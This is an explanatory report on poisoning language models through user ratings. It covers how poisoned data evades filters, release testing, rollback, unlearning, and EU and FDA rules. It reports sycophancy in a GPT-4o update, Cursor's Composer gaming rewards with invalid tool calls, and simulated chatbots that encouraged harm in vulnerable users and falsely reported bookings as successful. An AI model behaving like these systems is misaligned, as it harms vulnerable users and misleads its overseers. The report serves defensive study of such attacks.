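Many filters look for unusual examples, but tests show that they can miss most malicious ones. Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, studied an attacker who contributes ordinary-looking mathematics questions and answers that train the model to reveal questions other people contributed. In one model, the share of these questions that the attacker could recover nearly word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.4%.

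Furukawa and Oprea mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones and tried to find the poisoned ones with three anomaly detectors and an AI judge. The best detector found 39% of the poisoned examples, and about 63% of the examples it flagged were harmless. The AI judge found 4%. Most of the other setups found none, because the poisoned examples were well written and on topic.

Filters for web text have the same weakness. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) compared published sets of poisoned data with clean versions of the same data, and the shares that passed filtering differed by at most 6.4 percentage points. One widely used quality filter passed 42.6% of the text from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately corrupted training data, but only 11.2% of real English web pages.

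None of these filters was built for ratings. Judging text quality would probably help even less with ratings, since the chatbot wrote the rated answers.

### Testing each rating's effect

A provider can judge a rating by its effect on the model rather than by how it looks. In a defence called "reject on negative impact", the provider trains one copy of the model with the rating and another without it. It tests both copies on trusted questions kept out of training, and discards the rating if the copy trained with it scores lower. Nelson and colleagues used this approach on SpamBayes, with mixed results.

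Retraining a spam filter is quick because it means recounting words. For a language model, testing 10,000 ratings one at a time would take 10,001 training runs, or more than a year of computing at an hour per run. The effect of a single rating could also be too small to distinguish from chance.

Providers can reduce the computation needed by testing ratings in groups, such as all those from one account. With 100 groups, they need 101 runs, but rejecting a group also discards any honest ratings in it. They could also run the tests on a smaller model, though Fu and colleagues found that the same poisoned data can affect one model strongly and another hardly at all.

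A third shortcut estimates a rating's effect without a full training run, using the same product *g* · *h* as in test-time learning. *g* is the direction in which the rating would move the weights, and *h* is the direction that would improve the model's answers to the trusted questions. If the product is clearly negative, the rating would pull the model away from the trusted answers. The provider needs to calculate *g* only once per rating, and can save more work by looking only at the weights in an adapter. But the estimate is reliable only for small steps, and a rating's effect can change as the model learns from other ratings. FLTrust, a defence for federated learning, uses a related idea. The server calculates its own update from a small set of trusted data and gives less weight to participants whose updates point in a different direction.

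All these versions depend on what the trusted questions cover. If none of them concerns the medicine, a false rating about it may leave the score unchanged, just as the general-knowledge score stayed unchanged in the experiments by Hillel and colleagues. Adding a question about every obscure medicine would help, but the provider would need the correct answers, and could train the model on those instead of on users' ratings.

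### Privacy, delay and what providers disclose

To cap an account's influence or find groups of fake accounts, a provider has to know which ratings came from the same person. This conflicts with privacy measures such as Anthropic's removal of user IDs. A provider can apply its caps before removing the IDs, or replace each ID with a random code. The codes would let the provider trace a bad batch later, but they would also keep each person's conversations linked.

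Waiting periods and minimum numbers of raters slow the model's improvement, especially on rare subjects, where it may need corrections most. They are also a problem for developers who want a model to learn from users within hours, as Cursor's do with its coding agent.

Huang and colleagues, who worked with Chatbot Arena's developers, reported in 2025 that the site already used bot protection, rate limits and detection of malicious users, and was adding logins and CAPTCHAs. At the time, its developers knew of no attempt to manipulate the site's rankings.

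Less is publicly known about the safeguards in commercial chatbots. The feedback rules from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic described earlier cover consent, storage and human review, but not whether the companies cap the ratings from each account, search for coordinated groups or test the effect of ratings before training. The companies may do all of this without disclosing it. They have a reason to keep exact thresholds secret, since if the limit were five ratings per account, an attacker who knew it could send exactly five from each.

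## How is a bad update caught, and can it be undone?

Poisoned ratings that get past a provider's filters influence the weights of the model's next version. The provider can still reject that version in testing, limit it to a small group of users, or go back to the old one. Providers have used these steps to reverse changes that many users noticed. A false claim on a rare subject could get past all of these steps, and it could return after a rollback if the provider trains on the same ratings again.

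### Release gates

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested ChatGPT updates before release at that time. A new version answered test questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality. Company experts also talked to it to judge its behavior, and safety tests checked its answers to malicious users and to people asking about suicide or health.

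Only some of these results could block a release. The blocking tests mostly covered direct harm by a malicious user, such as someone asking the model for dangerous help. OpenAI was also developing tests for deception and hallucinations (made-up facts), but used them mainly to track progress. A false claim planted through ratings would probably have looked like a hallucination, so the update might have gone out even if a test had found the claim.

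Blocking every update that fails a test can also block many harmless ones. Suppose an update must pass 100 independent tests, and a harmless update has a 1% chance of failing each one by chance. About 63% of harmless updates would then fail at least one. The provider could repeat failed tests, loosen the limits or let a person decide, but each of these also makes a slightly harmful update more likely to be released.

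### Staged release and monitoring

A version that passes the gate may first go to a small share of users. In an A/B test, the provider assigns some users at random to the new version, leaves the others on the old one, and compares the two groups. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

Releasing an update to a small share of traffic limits the damage but also gives the provider fewer chances to see a rare fault. If a service handles 10 million conversations a day and gives the new version 1% of them, a fault that affects one in 10,000 of those conversations will occur about ten times a day. Someone still has to recognise the fault, report it and connect it to the update.

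After the full release, the provider can watch for drift, a gradual change in the model's behaviour or in how people respond to it. Drift is hard to interpret when several things change at once. In 2026, three product changes made Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, worse without altering the model's weights. According to Anthropic, each change affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. The company began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it struggled to distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Neither its tests nor its staff's own use of the product initially reproduced the problems.

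InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff had been using different builds of the product from the public, and that the company's tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality caused by a change to the model's instructions. Anthropic has since promised broader tests and more gradual releases, with soak periods in which a change runs for a while before it reaches more users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

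OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI did not attribute the problem to an attacker.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes the ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account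 separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

Most test results looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. But their approval was weaker evidence than it appeared, because OpenAI had trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings and then used the same kind of rating to help judge it. A poisoned update could pass an A/B test even more easily, because most users in the test would never ask about the subject the attacker had targeted.

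Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy and had researchers working on related problems, but its release process didn't include a specific test for it. The company had to weigh a few testers' impressions against positive metrics, and it released the update.

Staff then monitored the model for two days, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night, OpenAI reduced the problem without changing the weights by editing the system prompt, the instructions that the model reads before a conversation. On Monday, it began returning all users to the previous version. This took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

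OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality problems as possible reasons to block a release, even if the A/B results look good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a version early. These changes should be better at catching a broad shift in tone, which a tester can notice in ordinary conversation, than a false claim about a rare subject.

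### A new version every five hours

Cursor has much less time to test each version of its coding agent, Composer. Jackson and colleagues explain that in each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's use of the current version, turns users' reactions into rewards and calculates new weights. It then runs the new version through its own tests, including CursorBench, and releases it if nothing has become significantly worse. The whole process takes about five hours.

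Cursor updates its model quickly because its training method works best on data from the same model that it is training. Older data increases the risk of reinforcing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. Cursor had already used this approach for its Tab model. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain reported that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, and that releasing a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

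In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give sample sizes or margins of error. Whether an edit stays in the code is probably a better measure than a thumbs up, because flattery can't affect it much. But an insecure edit may stay for months because nobody notices the flaw, and it would count as a success.

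Composer also learned two ways of avoiding low rewards. The first involved tool calls, which Composer often has to make, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally left invalid calls out of the training data, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by making them on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples. The second way was to ask questions instead of making risky edits.

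Jackson and colleagues argue that a model is less likely to get away with such behaviour in real use than in a simulation, because people with work to do won't put up with it. This is convincing for faults that get in users' way, but less so for false claims that users can't check. The argument also assumes that most people giving feedback on the subject are honest.

Cursor noticed the drop in editing because it already measured editing, while OpenAI had no comparable measure for flattery. Short update cycles also leave people less time to notice problems that aren't measured. OpenAI took two days to be sure there was a problem with GPT-4o. In that time, a provider on a five-hour cycle could release nine more versions, each built on the faulty one.

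### Harm to a small group of users

An update can also treat most people well but harm a few, and an overall score may not show that harm. Williams and colleagues simulated a provider that repeatedly retrains a chatbot on its users' ratings. They started with a small Llama model that had already had safety training, used other AI models to play the users, and retrained the chatbot with a version of KTO.

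In one experiment, users discussed problems such as drug use with a chatbot acting as a therapist. In one version, 98% of users rewarded appropriate advice, and the other 2% gave a thumbs up when the chatbot encouraged the harmful behaviour. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% while still giving the others appropriate advice. It told them apart by the background information in each conversation, which described some users as dependent or easily convinced. Similar targeting appeared even when the background didn't describe those users as gullible.

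Suppose a test gives an acceptable answer one point and a harmful answer none. If the model always harms that 2% of users and nobody else, its average score falls only from 1 to 0.98. If the test includes nobody like them, the score doesn't fall at all. With 2% of users affected, the model that Williams and colleagues tested scored no differently from the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language. The poisoned ratings about invented animals also left general-knowledge scores unchanged.

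The usual remedies had mixed results. Adding safety examples, which made up as much as 75% of the training data in some runs, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Williams and colleagues also had another AI model remove harmful conversations before training. After this filtering, a booking assistant stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to discourage people from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

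All the users were simulated, and the researchers acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. The experiments still show that a model can learn to treat a small group differently without anyone planning it. An attacker might exploit this by posing as members of a particular group and rewarding harmful answers, though the study didn't test this.

Breaking results down by group can reveal differences that an average can hide. For example, after OpenAI's models began to mention goblins unusually often, OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traced much of the problem to an optional "Nerdy" personality. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, so the rate per response was almost 80 times as high with it as without it. OpenAI could make this comparison because it knew which word to count and had a record of each user's chosen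 personality.

### How many test prompts are enough?

If a behaviour appears in a share *p* of answers, the chance that *n* random prompts all miss it is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the provider needs

*n* = log 0.05 / log(1 − *p*), or about 3/*p*

| How often the behaviour appears | Random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it once | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 prompts |
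|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | About 300 | Over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | About 3,000 | 63% |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 10% |
| 1 in 200,000 | About 600,000 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10 million | About 30 million | 0.01% |

These figures hold only if the test prompts resemble real use and someone recognises the behaviour when it appears. Showing that an update made a rare fault more common takes many more prompts. If the rate doubles from 1 to 2 in 10,000, the provider needs to test each version on about 235,000 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the change, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

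Testing specific subjects takes far fewer prompts than testing at random. Suppose one prompt in 10,000 concerns an obscure medicine, and the model repeats a false claim in 10% of its answers about it. The provider would need about 300,000 random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the claim at least once, but only 29 questions about the medicine. With about 29,000 prompts, it could test 1,000 subjects this way.

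The provider can use its training log to choose which subjects to test, starting with those where ratings have suddenly increased or come mostly from a few accounts. It can then ask the old and new versions the same questions about those subjects. If the old version makes a particular claim in 10 of 100 answers and the new one makes it in 40, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and a person can check which version is right. But these questions may miss a backdoor if they don't contain its trigger, and they may miss effects on subjects that the training data never mentioned.

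Providers can also compare versions on past conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes a method that replaces the old model's answer in a ChatGPT conversation with one written by the new model. Another model then checks the new answers for 20 known kinds of misbehaviour, and an automated audit looks for new kinds. The team analysed about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5 models, and the typical forecast of how often a misbehaviour would occur after release was off by a factor of 1.5.

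The method predicted large changes better than small ones. In 13 comparisons where the frequency of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 12 times, compared with 7 for tests built from deliberately difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4, its forecasts were no more accurate overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its worst forecast for that model was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, 21 times lower than the actual rate of 35.2. The researchers attribute that error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product.

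Models also rarely recognise these simulated conversations as tests, which helps because a model may behave better when it recognises one. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the simulated conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all of the traditional tests.

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), simulating deployment can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A planted claim about a medicine could easily appear less often than that, and the checking model may lack the information to identify it as false.

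Outsiders can run a weaker form of the same test on public data. OpenAI also made forecasts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, and these were typically within a factor of three of the real rates of bad behaviour. In 64% of cases, the researchers could use these conversations to tell which of two models would misbehave less, while guessing would be right about half the time.

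### Going back to an earlier version

Rollback works only if the provider still has the old version and knows what has changed since. A useful record includes the weights, the training data and its dates, the reward settings, and the system prompt. After its problems with Claude Code, Anthropic said it would track versions of its system prompts more carefully.

The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more good updates the provider loses by rolling back. A provider that releases a version every five hours will have released 144 by the time it discovers a planted claim that went unnoticed for 30 days. If the claim entered with the first of them, a rollback discards a month of legitimate improvements. It also can't undo what users have already done with the model's answers, such as adding insecure code to their own software.

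A rollback restores the old weights but leaves the bad ratings in the training log. Suppose version 4 learned a false claim from ratings collected in March, and the provider returns to version 3. If the provider then trains version 3 on all the ratings from March and April, the model will learn the same claim again. Removing the ratings from the attacker's accounts may not be enough, because honest users may have approved answers in April in which version 4 repeated the claim.

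OpenAI's models had a habit of mentioning goblins, which returned in a similar way. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality had favoured answers that mentioned such creatures, and the habit spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI also used its models' answers as examples in later fine-tuning, which can reinforce the habit. It retired the personality in March 2026, and also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many mentions of goblins. OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress them.

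Filtering was possible in that case because "goblin" is an easy word to search for. A false medical claim can be worded in many ways, and a habit of writing insecure code may have no distinctive words.

### Retraining without the poison

After a rollback, the provider can remove the poisoned ratings and retrain the old version on the rest. This takes much less training than building a new model, because the provider repeats only the updates made since the attack. Retraining is harder for a system like Cursor's, whose method works best on fresh data from the model being trained. Much of the data collected since the attack would have come from the versions the provider is discarding.

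Retraining reliably removes the effect only if the provider finds nearly all the poisoned examples. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any left unidentified can put a backdoor back into the retrained model. In the medicine example, honest users gave the false claim 10 approvals and 90 rejections, and the attacker added 300 approvals. If the provider removed 219 of the attacker's approvals, the claim would still have 91 approvals against 90 rejections.

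| Share of the attacker's ratings that the provider finds | False approvals left | Support for the claim after removal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 77.5% |
| 50% | 150 | 64.0% |
| 80% | 60 | 43.8% |
| 90% | 30 | 30.8% |
| 99% | 3 | 12.6% |
| All | 0 | 10.0% |

If the provider can't tell which ratings are false, it can leave out all 400 ratings on the medicine. This also removes the 90 honest rejections, which could have corrected the model's original tendency to repeat the claim. For a rare subject that loss may be acceptable, since the provider could replace the ratings with a few answers that an expert has checked.

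### Unlearning

Unlearning methods try to remove the effect of chosen training examples by adjusting the finished model, without retraining it. A provider might want this if it discovers an attack late or no longer has the old version. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight methods on image classifiers and language models. They gave each method every poisoned example, which a real provider would rarely have, and a fairly large computing budget. No method removed the effects of all the attacks. The researchers saw some promise in the methods, but concluded that these offer only limited benefit over retraining.

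An unlearning method may stop a model from reproducing examples without removing the behaviour it learned from them. *Position* (2026), which criticises researchers' loose use of the term "unlearning", therefore recommends poisoning as a test case. An attacker wants to change what the model does on new inputs, so testing the model's behaviour shows whether the influence is gone.

Results also depend on the attack. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on an image classifier whose training data contained false labels. Two methods preserved general accuracy but left the classifier agreeing with nearly all of the false labels, so a provider that checked only general accuracy would have thought they had worked. With a third method, general accuracy fell when the number of poisoned images rose from 2,500 to 5,000.

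Unlearning methods designed for poisoning, sometimes called corrective unlearning, are meant to work even when the provider has found only part of the poisoned data. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get rapidly worse when the provider has identified less than 80% of the manipulated data. Schoepf and Foster's method reduced the average loss of accuracy to 1.41%, from 5.68% with an earlier method.

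A more hopeful result comes from Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*. Their method doesn't need the original training data, only a small set of new examples with the same kind of corruption. The provider briefly trains the poisoned model on these examples, which strengthens the bad behaviour, and then moves the weights in the opposite direction:

repaired weights = poisoned weights − α × (weights after the extra training − poisoned weights)

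The number α controls the size of the correction. The method nearly eliminated backdoors with little loss of accuracy, but the provider must know what kind of corruption to imitate. The provider might know this for the claim about the medicine once someone has discovered it, but not for a backdoor whose trigger is unknown.

None of these studies tested poisoned chatbot ratings. If the false claim is known, a provider could also fine-tune the model on correct answers, much as 100 examples of the opposite behaviour weakened the backdoor in GPT-3.5. After any repair, the provider should test the model again with new wordings of the questions that exposed the fault. A better benchmark score isn't enough to show that the repair worked, because the safety examples used by Williams and colleagues raised the scores but left most of the harmful behaviour in place.

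## What do laws and standards require of systems that keep learning?

Approval normally applies to one version of a product, but a product that learns from its users may later behave differently from the version an assessor examined. An article in the National Law Review describes self-modifying software as the main challenge for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in regulating AI in medical devices. Requiring a new approval for every update would make improvement slow and expensive, but if no update needed one, the original approval would soon become meaningless. The European Union and the FDA have settled on a similar compromise, in which the developer describes future changes in advance and updates that fit the description don't need a new approval.

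These rules bind only the makers of certain products. The most detailed descriptions of poisoning come from security organisations, whose advice is voluntary.

### Which systems the EU's AI Act covers

The AI Act places its strictest requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. Some systems are high-risk because of how they are used. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services as examples. Others are high-risk because they are products, such as medical devices, that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, or because they help keep such products safe.

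The requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. It did not postpone the Act's articles on reassessment and monitoring, but these apply only to high-risk systems, so they have little practical effect before those dates.

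Systems already on the market by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear how this exemption applies to an older system that keeps learning, because its provider never had an assessment under the Act in which to describe the learning in advance.

### Feedback loops and data poisoning

The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists the EU AI Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Providers of high-risk systems that keep learning must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, a recruitment system might rank women too low and then learn from the company's hiring records. If the company hired mostly men because it followed the ranking, those records would seem to confirm the ranking.

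False ratings can create a similar loop. The model writes a false claim, an attacker approves it, and the claim returns as training data. But the article refers to biased outputs and doesn't mention dishonest users. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses feedback loops as a problem of natural robustness, meaning how well a model copes with changes in its data that aren't attacks.

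Article 15 separately requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change how the systems behave by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must also have measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate the training data.

The article is better read as covering dishonest thumbs-up ratings, because it names data poisoning without limiting who carries it out. A provider might argue that anyone who uses the button is an authorised user, but permission to rate answers doesn't include permission to corrupt the model. The article doesn't prescribe any particular defence, so a provider could choose caps on each account, trusted test questions or something else. The words "where appropriate" also leave room to argue that a costly measure is unnecessary.

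The article covers memory poisoning less clearly. It defines data poisoning as manipulation of a training dataset, and an assistant's stored notes are not training data. But the general duty to resist attempts to alter a system's outputs is broad enough to include attacks on those notes.

The Omnibus also lets a high-risk system automatically satisfy Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products. This saves duplicate paperwork but isn't meant to exempt companies from protecting against poisoning, because their declaration under that Act has to cover the Article 15 requirements.

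### Changes determined in advance

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after any substantial modification, meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee or plan for and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

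The European Commission's *Article 43* page makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change to such a system isn't a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Commission's *Recital 128* describes "learning" as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. This could cover an assistant that changes its behaviour only through stored memories.

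CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that learning from user feedback can qualify for the exception if its effects on performance stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. CERRE is a Brussels think tank, and members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the paper or gave input.

Planning to retrain on ratings does not mean a provider has planned for false ones. If poisoned ratings push the system outside its documented limits, the exception for planned changes no longer applies and the provider needs a new assessment. But the provider has to notice the change first, and the limits may be wide, since CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the original assessment. For most high-risk uses outside biometrics, the provider also carries out the assessment itself, without an outside body.

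Small changes can also add up. Suppose a recruitment system's documentation allows the error rate to rise by at most one percentage point per update. If the provider compares each version only with the previous one, 12 monthly updates could raise the error rate by 12 points without breaking the limit. Comparing each version with the one originally assessed would cap the total increase at one point. Article 43 doesn't specify which comparison to use.

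CERRE suggests regulators could periodically check whether a series of small updates amounts to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to companies' compliance work. It also recommends that routine updates generally be exempt from the reassessment rules. That exemption would suit companies that update often, but it is reasonable if someone checks the updates' cumulative effect. In June 2026, the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification.

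The Act is also unclear about testing updates on real users. It exempts testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. CERRE notes that an A/B test inside a live service could count either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. If it counts as deployment, a high-risk system could need a new assessment before the test begins.

### Monitoring after release

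*Article 72* requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime and use it to check that the system still complies. The plan for this monitoring is part of the technical documentation. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the system interacts with other AI systems.

CERRE gives the example of a hospital where one system estimates the risk of surgery and another uses the estimate to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. An update makes the first system more accurate, but the second may receive estimates outside the range its developers tested. Each system might pass its own checks while patients receive worse care. A poisoned update to the first system could affect the second in the same way.

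The article doesn't require a provider to look for coordinated accounts or to keep a record of who supplied each rating. The original Act required the Commission to issue a binding template for monitoring plans. The Omnibus replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the first high-risk requirements apply.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

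In the US, a manufacturer generally has to apply to the FDA again when a software change could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices*. The manufacturer can get certain future changes approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews together with the application for the device.

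The FDA published its final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and, according to the National Law Review, reissued it on 18 August 2025. The guidance makes recommendations, but the duty to apply for approval is binding. A plan should describe the intended changes, the method for developing, validating and releasing them, and their likely impact (Federal Register, 2024).

The method is the part that matters most for poisoning. According to Mondaq's *FDA's Final Guidance Provides Practical Approach for AI-Enabled Devices Implementing Post-Market Modifications*, it must cover how the manufacturer manages data, retrains the model, evaluates performance and carries out the update for each modification. The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks for the software and the whole device.

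Suppose a company sells software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its approved plan allows retraining every three months on new scans that two radiologists have labelled independently. The company may release an update only if it detects at least 92% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans and flags no more than 10% of healthy patients.

In June, the retrained software detects 94% of strokes and wrongly flags 8% of healthy patients. The company followed the plan and met both limits, so it can release the update without another application.

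In September, the company wants the software to learn from doctors' clicks on "agree" and "disagree" instead of the radiologists' labels. The new version detects 95% of strokes, but the plan does not allow this source of data. Because the change could significantly affect safety, the company would have to apply to the FDA again before releasing it. It would also have to apply again if it wanted the software to decide which patients can safely go home, because the FDA approved the software only for flagging strokes.

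The rule about labels is mainly meant to ensure accuracy, but it would also prevent a dishonest user from poisoning the software through clicks. The performance limits protect less against a rare fault, because a fixed set of test scans could easily miss it. The FDA could also approve a plan that uses doctors' feedback, and protection would then depend on how the plan requires the company to check that feedback.

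### Voluntary security classifications

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, AI 100-2, that gives developers a common vocabulary for attacks on AI. Its 2025 edition groups attacks on generative AI by the attacker's goal: making the system less available or useful, corrupting its outputs, extracting private information, or enabling misuse that the provider tried to block. For example, a planted claim about a medicine corrupts outputs, while a customer who trains away a model's refusals enables misuse. The taxonomy also describes defences and their limits, but companies have no legal duty to adopt these defences.

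Security teams can use MITRE ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, to plan tests and record incidents. It has one entry for poisoning training data and another for poisoning an AI agent's context. The second entry distinguishes between poisoning stored memory and poisoning the current conversation. ATLAS also lists Tay as a case of poisoning, although the public evidence that users retrained Tay is weak.

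OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes short lists of the risks it considers most important. Data and model poisoning, which includes poisoning during fine-tuning, is fourth on its 2025 list for applications built on language models. Its first list for AI agents, published in December 2025, has a separate entry for memory and context poisoning. Developers can use these entries as a reminder to test for such attacks, but the entries don't set a maximum success rate for attacks or certify that a product is safe.

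### Which channels the rules reach

| Channel | Binding rules on learning or poisoning | Closest voluntary guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Provider retraining on ratings | AI Act if the system is high-risk; FDA rules if it is a medical device | Data poisoning in NIST, MITRE and OWASP |
| Customer fine-tuning | AI Act if the customer's system is high-risk; FDA rules for a medical device | OWASP on data and model poisoning; NIST on misuse |
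| Persistent memory | Article 15's general duty to resist attacks, if the system is high-risk | MITRE and OWASP on memory poisoning |
| Test-time learning | AI Act if the system is high-risk, with limits on the changes set in advance | General entries on data poisoning |
| Training on users' devices | AI Act if the system is high-risk; FDA rules for a medical device | NIST on poisoned model updates |

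A general chatbot that its provider retrains on ratings is not normally high-risk, so Articles 15, 43 and 72 don't apply to it. CERRE explains that such systems also have no initial assessment defining their purpose, so there is no approved version to compare later ones with.

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. According to DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's guidelines on them are not binding. Providers must document their models and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of models that could cause harm on a very large scale must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

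These duties could cover an attack that planted a dangerous backdoor in a leading model, but are much less likely to cover one that planted a false claim about an obscure medicine. None of them specifically requires a provider to limit the ratings from each account or to check whether ratings are honest before training on them.

However, a company that uses the chatbot to build a tool for filtering job applicants becomes the provider of a high-risk system and has to meet Article 15. The rules are less clear when staff use an ordinary assistant to summarise or compare CVs but rank the candidates themselves. For AI agents, the law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines would also treat linked actions by several systems as high-risk if they serve a high-risk purpose.

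The company responsible for the recruitment tool may know nothing about the ratings used to train the chatbot. Its supplier could replace the underlying model with a version trained on poisoned feedback, and the tool would change without any action by the company. If a company turns a system into a high-risk one, the Omnibus requires the system's original provider to tell that company about known limitations and failures. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly stated that its system must not become a high-risk one. Suppliers of components must also agree in writing what information and help they will give, but CERRE finds it unclear whether that duty still applies when the original provider has made such a statement.
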